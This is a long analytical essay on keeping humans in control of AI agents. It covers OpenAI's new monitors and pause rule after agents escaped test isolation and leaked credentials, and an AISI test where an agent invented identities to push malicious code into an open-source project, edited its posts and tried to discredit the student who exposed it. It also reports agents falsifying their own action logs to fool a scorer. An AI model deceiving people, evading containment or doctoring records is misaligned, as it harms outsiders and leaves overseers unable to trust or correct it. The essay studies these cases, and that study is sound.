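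### OpenAI's remedies and the thirty-minute rule

OpenAI now uses automated monitors that examine an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Such monitors already covered most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not the tests that went wrong. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something worrying, and to page them at any hour for the most severe alerts. If the people paged cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

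By OpenAI's own description, as of late August people were supposed to pause the work, and the company was still building a system to end a test when they didn't respond. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, however, unresolved problems will pause the work automatically. OpenAI was also building tools to halt every run of a given test or type of agent at once, which would have helped its staff in July.

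Under this scheme, an hour could pass between a flag and a pause. That is too slow to have kept the first Hugging Face credentials off the message board, where they appeared after 26 minutes. But the agents didn't run their own commands on a Hugging Face server until eleven and a half hours after the first leak, so a pause within the hour would have prevented most of the damage.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company made this estimate after the incident, and after improving its monitors' ability to detect exactly this kind of behaviour. Paging the team would have helped only if someone had then stopped the run. The June alert reached the right people, who investigated it competently and let the run continue.

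The more important change is that a run should now stop after an alarm unless somebody can show that the alarm is false. In June, the run continued unless somebody chose to stop it. As long as staff follow the new rule, doubt, distraction or an unanswered phone now leads to a stopped run, which is the safer result.

They will have reasons to bend it. A false alarm pauses an experiment, and a tired engineer who has dismissed ten alerts may dismiss the eleventh on little evidence, as users of coding agents do with permission prompts. Half an hour is also little time to read a long transcript, so she will probably depend on a summary written by another AI model.

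OpenAI concedes much of this, writing that preventing such incidents requires safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". Its end goal for severe problems is a fully autonomous shutdown. It also writes that AI systems must always remain under meaningful human control, which can look contradictory because the plan takes people out of the decision to shut an agent down.

They are compatible because stopping a test is easy to reverse. A fuse leaves a house's owner in control, since the owner can inspect the wiring and switch the power back on. Restarting is the decision that needs a person, and it can usually wait until somebody understands the problem. OpenAI says its new procedures will also specify who may approve a restart. Its people's clearest mistake in July was resuming the tests after two days, when they had repaired the service but did not understand what the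 agents had been doing with it.

An automatic stop is at level 7 on Sheridan's scale, since the computer acts and then informs the person. Mindell would probably still find people in such a system, because people decide what triggers the stop. The strong version of his thesis also depends on whether those people keep the authority and the knowledge to refuse a restart. The training pauses that OpenAI announced after the incident show that it had that authority, at least for a time.

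### The maintainer who refused

AISI tests frontier models for the British government. In late July it was comparing two simulated networks by having agents try to break into them, in 122 runs with seven models. It had switched off the developers' safety filters against hacking and allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the incident that followed.

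In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. The rate overstates how widespread the problem was, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent.

That agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept its pull request. When people challenged the request in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under another name. It also messaged people directly to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run its code. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained,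 potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

The maintainer refused the code after Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned that it contained malware. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), the agent responded to the warning by trying to discredit Demir from a second account. iTnews' *How a Texas student blew the whistle on a rogue AI* reports that he learned only later that he had been arguing with an AI agent and not a human hacker.

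AISI's staff responded quickly once they had an alert. On the morning of July 28, a security monitor flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. The team that ran the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, found the malicious pull request, and ended every run within an hour. People who understood the test looked first and stopped it at once, as OpenAI's new rule is meant to ensure. But the activity had begun on July 25, and nobody at AISI knew about it for three days. They found out because a general monitor, which was not built to watch evaluations, flagged the agent's unusual traffic.

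### Why this check held, and why AISI distrusts it

In Anthropic's experiment with coding agents, testers approved more than five out of six dangerous commands. The maintainer had several advantages over them. The request came from strangers, so it lacked the trust people give an assistant working on their behalf. Maintainers of public projects also know that strangers sometimes submit bad code, and they routinely refuse requests. In the study by Yu and colleagues, reviewers approved only about a third of agents' pull requests to public projects.

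The project's rules also helped. New code is merged only after somebody with the authority approves it, and the agent could not change that by arguing. This is level 5 on Sheridan's scale. The maintainer could take a day or a week to decide, and the code would stay unmerged in the meantime.

Above all, the maintainer didn't have to believe the agent. Anyone could read the code, and a person with no connection to the agent had done so. The agent's false identities could praise the code and attack Demir, but they couldn't change what the code did. AISI mentions a member of the public who suspected the code and opened it in an isolated environment built for that purpose. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown*, concludes that approvers need context independent of the agent's own account.

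The case is good evidence that human approval can stop a deceptive agent. It is only one case, however, and its success was partly luck, since nobody had assigned Demir to look at that project. AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier" that would hold against a more capable agent.

A simple calculation supports the warning. If 95 of every 100 maintainers would refuse such code, agents that tried 20 projects would still have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one approval. A human con artist faces the same odds, but each attempt takes him days of work, while copies of an agent can make the attempts in parallel. AISI also saw agents leave public messages for one another, and later agents reused accounts and files that earlier ones had left behind.

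AISI is therefore tightening controls on what agents can reach online and building live monitoring that can block actions during an evaluation, neither of which relies on maintainers. It also says that good containment shouldn't depend on the model choosing not to test its limits.

### The six conditions in July

| Condition | OpenAI's staff | AISI's staff | The maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees what matters | In fragments, spread over several teams | Not until July 28 | Yes, with help from a student |
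| Has time | Eight days from the June 27 alert, but too little on July 19 | Not before the first actions, but enough to end the runs | Yes, the code waits for approval |
| Has the skill to judge | Yes, though staff misjudged the June alert | Yes | Yes |
| Can stop the machine | Yes, once they have found every run | Yes, within an hour | Can refuse the code, but can't stop the agent trying elsewhere |
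| Is worth keeping | Yes, but OpenAI had not extended its best monitors to these tests | Yes, but without monitoring built for the test | Yes |
| Is not worked against | No | Partly; the agents left AISI's own systems alone | No |

The skill row is encouraging. The experts mostly acted well when they had the relevant facts and the authority to act. Their failures came from missing or scattered facts, and from their decision to let the agents continue despite their own doubts. An organisation can fix those problems much more easily than it can restore lost skill.

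The last row is new because every vehicle in the earlier comparison met the sixth condition, whereas here agents set out to make the evidence misleading. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents extensively researched how to edit the records of their own actions because they expected the scorer to read them. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified some entries, all on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless they concern different runs or different copies of the records.

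OpenAI also found little evidence that its models tried to fool human reviewers. They targeted an automated scorer. That makes them different from an agent trying to escape its overseers, but a person who later reads a falsified transcript still gets the same false account as the scorer. The agent in AISI's test did target a person, and it altered its own posts after that person objected. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, suggests that organisations keep records an agent cannot change and ask whether the agent needs write access to anything investigators may later rely on.

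In both incidents the agents were trying to finish a task, or to look as if they had, and none appears to have been mainly trying to defeat its overseers. The incidents can still count as active loss of control, because the agents at OpenAI evaded the isolation that people had set up to contain them. Mindell's "wrapper of human control" existed in this case, but it was partly software that the agents learned to get around.

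A few agents wrote that the attack was clearly unethical and left the message board, and one refused to let another email the owner of a dataset. About 500 agents on the board did not join the attack, but they can't all be counted as refusing, since many may have finished their runs before it began. The explicit refusals show that the models could recognise that these actions were off limits. OpenAI is now training the models to stop or ask for clarification when a task turns out to be broken.

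### What tests with reduced safeguards can establish

Neither incident happened in ordinary use. Both organisations had removed filters that the public models have, and the tasks called for hacking. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, and agents were more likely to use the message board the longer they worked. AISI had misconfigured some task instructions, so agents wrongly believed they could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. Some agents went beyond it even with correct instructions. AISI had not told agents to leave outsiders alone, because that instruction had not seemed necessary before.

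After the incident, OpenAI measured how often its models tried to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which normally checks an agent's riskier actions before they run, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs tested. If OpenAI's own preliminary results are roughly right, customers are much less likely than researchers to encounter this behaviour. But a hundredfold reduction still leaves some cases when a company runs millions of agents.

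AISI found no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. Its analysis so far gives mixed evidence on how far its agent believed the people it was deceiving were real. An agent that mistakes real people for characters in an exercise poses a different problem from one that knows they are real, but the maintainer would have had to deal with the same pull request in either case.

The human responses in these incidents were real, not simulated. On-call staff made the June decision, Hugging Face's security team was defending live systems, and the maintainer was protecting a real project. OpenAI and AISI had more expertise in dangerous AI behaviour than nearly any company that will use agents, which makes their delays more worrying. But people who routinely provoke models into hacking may be slower than others to treat hacking as an emergency.

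The reduced safeguards are a normal part of work inside AI laboratories, which need to know what a model can do before they release it. The research model that did most of the damage was never meant for customers, and only a small number of OpenAI's staff used it. AISI concludes that harm can come from capable agents in internal research, as well as from people who misuse public products. Internal research often involves the newest models, their filters may be off, and few outsiders would notice if the people in charge stopped monitoring them.

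## AI laboratories automating their own research: which tasks people keep

The July incidents happened during tests at AI laboratories, where research staff also use agents for their ordinary work. That work is the most favourable case for the human-in-the-loop thesis. At the software company, reviewers fell behind as agents produced more code. At Anthropic and OpenAI, researchers seem to have moved to a different role, choosing projects and judging results while agents write code and run experiments, as one would expect from Mindell's rejection of the myth of replacement.

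The case also matters for loss of control. If AI systems did all the work of designing better AI systems, each generation could build the next without people, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. As long as people do a necessary part of the work, progress has to wait for them.

### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development (R&D) Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the non-profit Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, the AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy a solution with no person involved.

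According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so at least 64% was collaborative. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts the share Claude led at 1% in March, so nearly all of the rise came in the five months to August. Anthropic also said that Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work it measured.

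Anthropic derived the index from internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate them. If those models overrate Claude, the 26% is too high, but the rise would still be real as long as they overrated it equally in every month. The records also miss some of what people do, such as when two researchers decide over lunch to drop a project, which may never be written down.

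A bigger limitation is that Epoch's index measures how much of the work the AI does, not human control, which Sheridan's scale captures by showing who decides whether an action goes ahead. A researcher who checks every result and one who skims a summary could both count as supervising at AL4, and a single human sign-off is enough to keep a project out of AL5. The statement that nothing is fully autonomous therefore supports the weak version of the thesis but doesn't settle the strong version.

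Anthropic's monitoring figures are more informative about the strong version of the thesis. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. A program screens every action before it runs, usually within seconds. Of more than a billion decisions that month, it blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. Another program checks the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person.

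That is one case a week for every 600 agents running at a given moment. Researchers also look at the work of agents they started themselves, but the people who monitor the whole fleet see only what programs select, much as Waymo's assistants see only the cars that ask for help. Fifty cases may be enough if the programs rank them well. To find out, somebody would have to read a random sample of the transcripts the programs did not select.

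People at Anthropic still decide what the agents work on. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for AI R&D, and about 12% of the computing power for R&D that AI itself carried out. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company also plans to let outside evaluators work inside it with access comparable to that of its own employees.

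### OpenAI's automated research intern

In *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. This is its term for a system that works under a person's direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher, also under human supervision, by March 2028.

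OpenAI writes that "people still set our research priorities", choose which ideas and findings deserve more work, and decide when to expand, halt or release a system. By mid-August its research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets the 3.1 as the amount of work OpenAI hands over, not the number of researchers it could replace. In that account, people decide what needs doing and agents take on bounded pieces of it.

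OpenAI sorted the text its agents produce into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Every category grew between January and August, and high-level planning remained a minimal share. That fits the claim that people do the planning, but the amount of text is a poor measure of who decides, because a decision to abandon a project fits in one sentence while its code may run to thousands of lines.

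Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents therefore needed a good deal of steering, though they completed nearly half of these tasks without any. The figure covers only successes, and it counts a one-line hint the same as help that saved the task from failing.

The researchers also ask one another for help less often. Several teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken, and attendance has fallen so much that one team stopped. OpenAI says this removed a bottleneck, and it probably did. But office hours also helped teams learn what was going wrong across the company, and OpenAI's problem in June and July was that individual staff had each seen only some of the warning signs.

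### Agents left alone with a research question

The companies' figures can't show how far agents would get by themselves, because people steer them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed the steering. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. One question was whether a language model's personality can be split into traits and controlled by changing the model's internal weights. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate on new data.

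For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and unrestricted web access. One of the original paper's authors then graded the result as a conference reviewer would. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the reviewer has spent months on the same question.

The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing set-ups and running hundreds of experiments. They also reviewed the literature and wrote complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software around the agent, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Nine of the 11 colleagues who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

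The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with ideas much like the original authors', but dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. They then spent days adding checks and caveats to weak results. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

### What the human judges supplied

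The original authors wrote the questions, without hinting at promising approaches, and advised on budgets. At the end, they judged which flaws were fatal.

The agents had already received most of the criticisms from AI reviewers. Each agent could call on a reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and it never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds. In the study of prediction models, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap". The agent's final AI review had already included this criticism, noting that six failed statistics do not establish a general result. But the AI reviews listed the fatal objections among many minor ones, and the agents answered them all by narrowing their claims.

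Agents appear to be better at checking facts than at deciding whether a project is worth continuing. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subordinate agent invented or misreported a result, and the lead agent corrected all five before the final draft.

The experiment also casts some doubt on the idea that people can set goals and judge results while leaving the work in between to agents. Kirgis and colleagues divided the work this way and got two bad papers. A supervisor who checked in on the second day would probably have told the agent to start again. In OpenAI's data, people intervene partway through more than half of the longer tasks, which suggests that this steering is a large part of what they contribute.

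Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and had already answered the question in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But the failures were glaring, and a second agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol repeated most of them on one of the questions. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's stronger model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

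It is also uncertain how much the failures matter for AI progress. A laboratory might improve its models mostly by improving scores on measures it already has, which agents do well, and so need few original papers.

### A lasting role or a delay

Mindell's argument suggests that automation moves human work towards setting goals and judging results, and that people keep these tasks because they know what the work is for. In June 2026 Anthropic described a future of this kind, in which, The Decoder reports, people would keep control of the direction while a company of 100 did the work of 10,000 or more. Anthropic's other scenarios were a stall, which it thought unlikely, and full recursive self-improvement.

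A rival interpretation is that people keep only the tasks agents cannot do yet, and that agents will take over those too, as they have taken over coding. Experts disagreed about this at the workshop behind *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

When agents automate most of a job, the small part left to people can look secure. Suppose a project takes a researcher five days, four for coding and experiments and one for choosing and judging. If agents cut the four days to 0.4, the project takes 1.4 days, and she spends 71% of her time choosing and judging, up from 20%. Her role seems to have grown, although she does no more of that work than before.

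Her one day also limits the speed-up, since the project could go at most five times as fast even if agents did everything else instantly. In general, if people must do a share *h* of the original work, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/*h* (Amdahl's law). If agents then take over half of the judging, *h* falls from 20% to 10% and the limit rises from five to ten. On the rival reading, then, the last tasks people hand over increase the speed-up most.

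There is some evidence that agents are getting better at the judging. According to gentic.news's summary of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company compared its best model's choice of the next step in a research session with the human researcher's. The model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and choosing the next step is a smaller decision than choosing the project, but it is still the kind of judgement that people are supposed to keep.

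Kirgis and colleagues suggest how it could rise further. If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could train agents by rewarding work that the reviewers accept. But both of the agents' papers were bad, so the experiment couldn't show whether the reviewers recognised poor quality or would have rejected any paper. Giving the same reviewers the two human papers would be an easy first test.

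### What would tell the two readings apart

The most useful record would count human interventions each month on tasks of a fixed length, because people give agents harder tasks as the agents improve. It would separate corrections of the agent's mistakes from changes in what the person wants. It would also need to count the errors that people discover later, since people may intervene less only because they are checking less.

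| Corrections | Changes of goal | Errors found later | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level off well above zero | Continue | Steady | Agents have reached a limit and need people to succeed |
| Fall towards zero | Continue | Steady or fewer | People keep the goals but no longer need to steer |
| Fall towards zero | Fall towards zero | Steady or fewer | The human role was a delay |
| Fall | Fall | More | People have stopped checking |

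No laboratory has published a record of human interventions over time that holds task length constant and separates corrections from changes of goal. OpenAI's "over half" figure combines six months of data and counts every intervention alike. Interventions per session fell among Anthropic's staff in late 2025, which is some evidence against a fixed limit, but Anthropic did not control for task length or distinguish the two kinds of intervention.

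Changing goals is the part of the human role most likely to last, because it doesn't require people to be better than the agent at anything. A researcher can redirect an agent more capable than she is, just as a patient can refuse an operation that a surgeon recommends. This control rests on authority, so people lose it only if they give it up or a machine takes it. Here the human-in-the-loop thesis is a recommendation for how to design AI research, because Anthropic and OpenAI can choose to keep this authority but competition gives them reasons not to use it.

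### An outside look in November

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, is the best outside evidence so far. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times.

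METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the speed-up, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI. Even so, people remain in control of the process. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that most of the gain comes from researchers who use AI as an assistant, though METR also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". According to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

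So in October 2026 the division of labour still roughly fit Mindell's argument. Whether it will last depends on what would slow the agents down, and the evidence on that is thin. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion and changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster, so outsiders can't check METR's reasoning.

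The estimated speed-up is also uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, the kind on which agents already do best. In informal polls, employees with access to the newest internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. If they were even roughly right, the gap between 12 and two would suggest that something else, such as computing power or human decisions, was limiting the company's progress.

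The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes the opposing view in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, arguing that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away and that he sees no clear obstacle to it. He acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong, that bottlenecks could appear, or that the laboratories could choose to stop. The extrapolation assumes that agents will learn to choose and abandon projects as quickly as they learned to code. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that, but it used models that were already behind Anthropic's best.

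A faster pace of research can weaken human judgement even if people never delegate it to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review nearly four months after mid-July, and by then Anthropic had finished training at least two newer models.

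## Competition: safety pledges, pauses and the cost of keeping people in the loop

People at Anthropic and OpenAI still choose the projects and judge the results, but competition may make this hard to sustain. This objection to the human-in-the-loop thesis applies even where oversight works well, because rivals without human reviewers could put a company with excellent ones out of business.

### How rivals could drive out the reviewers

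In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, describes how competition leads companies to give up human oversight. Companies begin by checking their AI's output carefully. After months or years with nothing to correct, managers drop the checks "in the name of efficiency". They also give looser instructions, because a system that has run good advertising campaigns for a year doesn't seem to need a detailed brief. To carry out such instructions, the system may need a bank account, control over other AI systems, or the power to hire and fire. Companies that keep tighter control lose business to their competitors.

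Hendrycks argues that this competition is natural selection, which needs only three conditions. AI agents must vary, for instance in their goals, each generation must resemble the last, as it does when developers modify a version that worked, and some variants must spread faster than others. He expects agents with weak constraints to spread fastest, since an agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it. An agent that is awkward to switch off will also tend to stay in use longer.

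These conditions establish that selection occurs, but they leave its direction open. Hendrycks relies on the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait spreads. If firms keep their habits from year to year, it reduces to

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is the amount of oversight a firm uses, w is the factor by which the firm grows, and a bar marks an average across the market. Oversight declines only if the covariance is negative, meaning that firms with more oversight grow more slowly. Hendrycks assumes that they do, but one of his own examples points the other way. Internet Explorer lost its users partly because it had a reputation for poor security. Selection punished the unsafe product there because people could tell that it was unsafe.

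Selection through lost business alone is also slow. If firms without reviewers hold a tenth of a market and grow 5% a year faster than the others, they need about 45 years to reach half of it. Anthropic reports a 25% output gain from automatic approval, and a growth advantage of that size would shorten this to about ten years. Imitation is much faster, since a manager can copy a rival's practice in a week, but managers can decide against it and laws can forbid it.

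In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion without assuming that any AI seeks power. They observe that the economy serves people largely because it needs them. Labour has earned about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. People can buy things because they are paid to work. If AI does the work instead, most of the money stops going to workers, and companies and governments have less reason to care what people want.

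In their account, firms that keep strict human oversight suffer a "significant competitive disadvantage" because AI makes better and faster decisions. A company can also copy an AI system for the price of the computing, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers must pay payroll contributions and obey wage and safety rules for their human workers, and few of these obligations have an equivalent for AI. When people expect AI to take over a kind of work, they stop training for it, which could cause a shortage of qualified reviewers before the agents are good enough to do without them.

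Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that governments would correct the trend. Companies that profit from replacing people can use some of that money to influence law and public opinion, and a state funded by taxes on AI companies depends less on its citizens. If it went uncorrected, the trend would amount to passive loss of control across a whole society.

The argument is a chain, and each step needs an assumption that could fail:

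| Step | Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A firm saves money by removing people | The firm's own losses from extra failures are smaller than the saving | Failures are frequent, or expensive for the firm |
| The cheaper firm takes the market | Customers can't see the added risk or don't mind it | Buyers, insurers or licensing authorities prefer careful firms |
| Rivals have to follow | Firms can't hold back together | An agreement or a law binds all of them |
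| People find no other role | AI does nearly all mental work better | Controlling AI becomes a large part of human work |
| The change is hard to reverse | AI keeps improving, and those who profit block reform | Disruption interrupts progress, or voters act in time |

Hendrycks accepts the exception in the third row, writing that "unprecedented global and economic coordination" could stop the selection. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes the last row, objecting that *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by Kasirzadeh assume that technology advances without interruption while people lose their influence. If people lose their jobs and institutions weaken, the research and investment behind AI could suffer too. That is a reasonable criticism of the scenarios' end point, but much oversight could disappear before AI progress is interrupted.

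### What a reviewer is worth to a firm

The first row can be made exact. Let p be the share of actions in which review prevents a failure, F the loss that the firm itself bears from a failure, and c the cost of one review, including pay and delay. A firm that cares only about money keeps the reviewer if

p × F > c

If outsiders lose E from the same failure, society gains from keeping her whenever p × (F + E) > c. The firm and society disagree when c lies between p × F and p × (F + E).

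Take some invented numbers. A review costs $2 and prevents one failure in 10,000 actions. Each failure costs the firm $5,000 and outsiders $50,000.

| | Per action | Per million actions |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of review | $2.00 | $2.0 million |
| Firm's losses prevented | $0.50 | $0.5 million |
| Outsiders' losses prevented | $5.00 | $5.0 million |

The firm saves $1.50 per action if it drops the reviewer, while outsiders lose $5, so society as a whole is $3.50 worse off.

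This calculation leaves out competition, and a monopolist that cared only about money would also drop the reviewer. Competition matters when the owner wants to keep the reviewer anyway, out of conscience or caution. Keeping her costs $1.5 million per million actions, which a monopolist can pay out of its profits but a firm with thin margins cannot. Competition also raises c, since a customer who has to wait may go elsewhere.

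The firm may also misjudge p. If one action in 10,000 is a failure, there is a 37% chance that a reviewer who checks 10,000 actions will find nothing to stop (0.9999^10,000). Her manager will then see that the firm spent $20,000 and she caught nothing. Hendrycks expects firms to conclude from results like this that they don't need reviewers.

Sorting actions by risk changes the result a great deal. At these prices, the firm gains by reviewing any action with more than a 1 in 2,500 chance of failure, and review benefits society down to 1 in 27,500. Suppose a program could pick out the 1% of actions that contain 80% of the failures. One in 125 of those actions would fail, so each $2 review would save the firm $40 on average, even if it counted only its own losses. This gives an economic reason to follow the design prescription in Mindell's thesis, because people are more likely to stay in the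 loop when engineers send them the few decisions where their review is worth the money.

The example also assumes that the reviewer catches the failure. If she catches 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, her review is worth 75 cents to the firm and outsiders combined, so it isn't worth paying $2 for. If a classifier has already stopped 89% of the failures and she catches 5% of the rest, her review is worth 3 cents. So when competition leads a firm to drop its reviewers, it may only be ending a formality, but the loss is real if those reviewers were catching failures.

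A law could align the firm's interests with society's by making the firm pay for part of the damage. In the example, paying 30% of the outsiders' losses would raise the firm's benefit from the review to $2, which is what the review costs. Requiring full compensation would also work if victims could trace at least 30% of the failures to the firm.

It is hard to trace responsibility for what agents do. Kolt (2026), a law review article on the governance of AI agents, warns that the usual remedies for an unreliable human agent (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) may not work on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. It calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents visible and somebody liable. Liability is also limited because a firm worth $10 million can't lose more than that. If its agent might do a billion dollars of damage, the firm can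 ignore 99% of the damage when weighing its own losses. The threat of a lawsuit therefore deters firms least in the worst cases of loss of control.

### The reply: badly controlled AI does not pay

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and Sayash Kapoor take a more hopeful view. They expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, and people to remain in control of it.

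They concede a good deal to Hendrycks at the start. If a person must approve every action, they write, most of the benefit of automation disappears, so either she becomes a rubber stamp or a less safe system wins the market. They call this arrangement human-in-the-loop control, a much narrower use of the phrase than Mindell's. They see many other methods between approving everything and trusting the machine. An auditor can test a system before and during use, and a circuit breaker can stop it when it crosses a set limit. Engineers can also limit its access to what its task requires and make its actions reversible.

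Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI and specifying what it should do, much as factory workers moved from manual labour to supervising machines. They expect market forces to drive most of this shift, since "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense". In the model's terms, they think F is usually large.

The software company that set out to double its output provides a partial test of this prediction. It gained reviewers, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but each piece of AI work got less oversight. The number of people employed to control AI can therefore grow while their control weakens.

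Narayanan and Kapoor accept that markets don't always reward safety. They write that races to the bottom were common in American meatpacking, mining, steamboats and early aviation because companies could push the costs of accidents onto workers and customers. Each race ended when regulation forced the companies to bear those costs. The mechanism is the same as in the reviewer example, and Hendrycks would probably not dispute it. The two sides disagree about how often an agent's failures hurt the firm that runs it, and how soon regulators act when the failures hurt only other people.

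Driverless cars are their best case. Waymo expanded cautiously and leads its market, Cruise lost its licence and closed, and Uber sold its self-driving unit after safety failures. Their counterexample is social media, where TikTok pushed its rivals towards feeds that rely more on recommendation algorithms and regulators were slow to act. It is easier to identify whose car crashed than to prove what a feed did to a teenager.

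Agents fall on both sides of this line. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) describes an agent that ran into a problem during a routine task in April and deleted its company's database and all the backups. That company had a strong reason to add a check. Another agent in the paper got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. The user got what he wanted, and the people who lost their places may never have found out why, so the firm behind that agent has little market incentive to prevent a repeat.

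Both sides can also cite aviation, the industry on which much of Mindell's case rests. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that regulators held AI in aircraft to the existing safety standards. But Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* uses the Boeing 737 MAX as its example of self-regulation failing under competition, since pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the aircraft's limitations. Boeing had regulators and trained customers, and anyone could trace the crashes to it, but the market punished it only after people had died.

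Narayanan and Kapoor narrowed and clarified their position in September 2025 in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that benefits and risks arise when companies deploy AI, which leaves society many chances to intervene, and that controlling AI without first aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The July 2026 incidents, in which OpenAI's agents got past their isolation twice, count against that last claim. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the safeguards were reduced, and that they had already listed the remedies OpenAI then chose, such as monitors and automatic shutdown, which need no scientific breakthrough.

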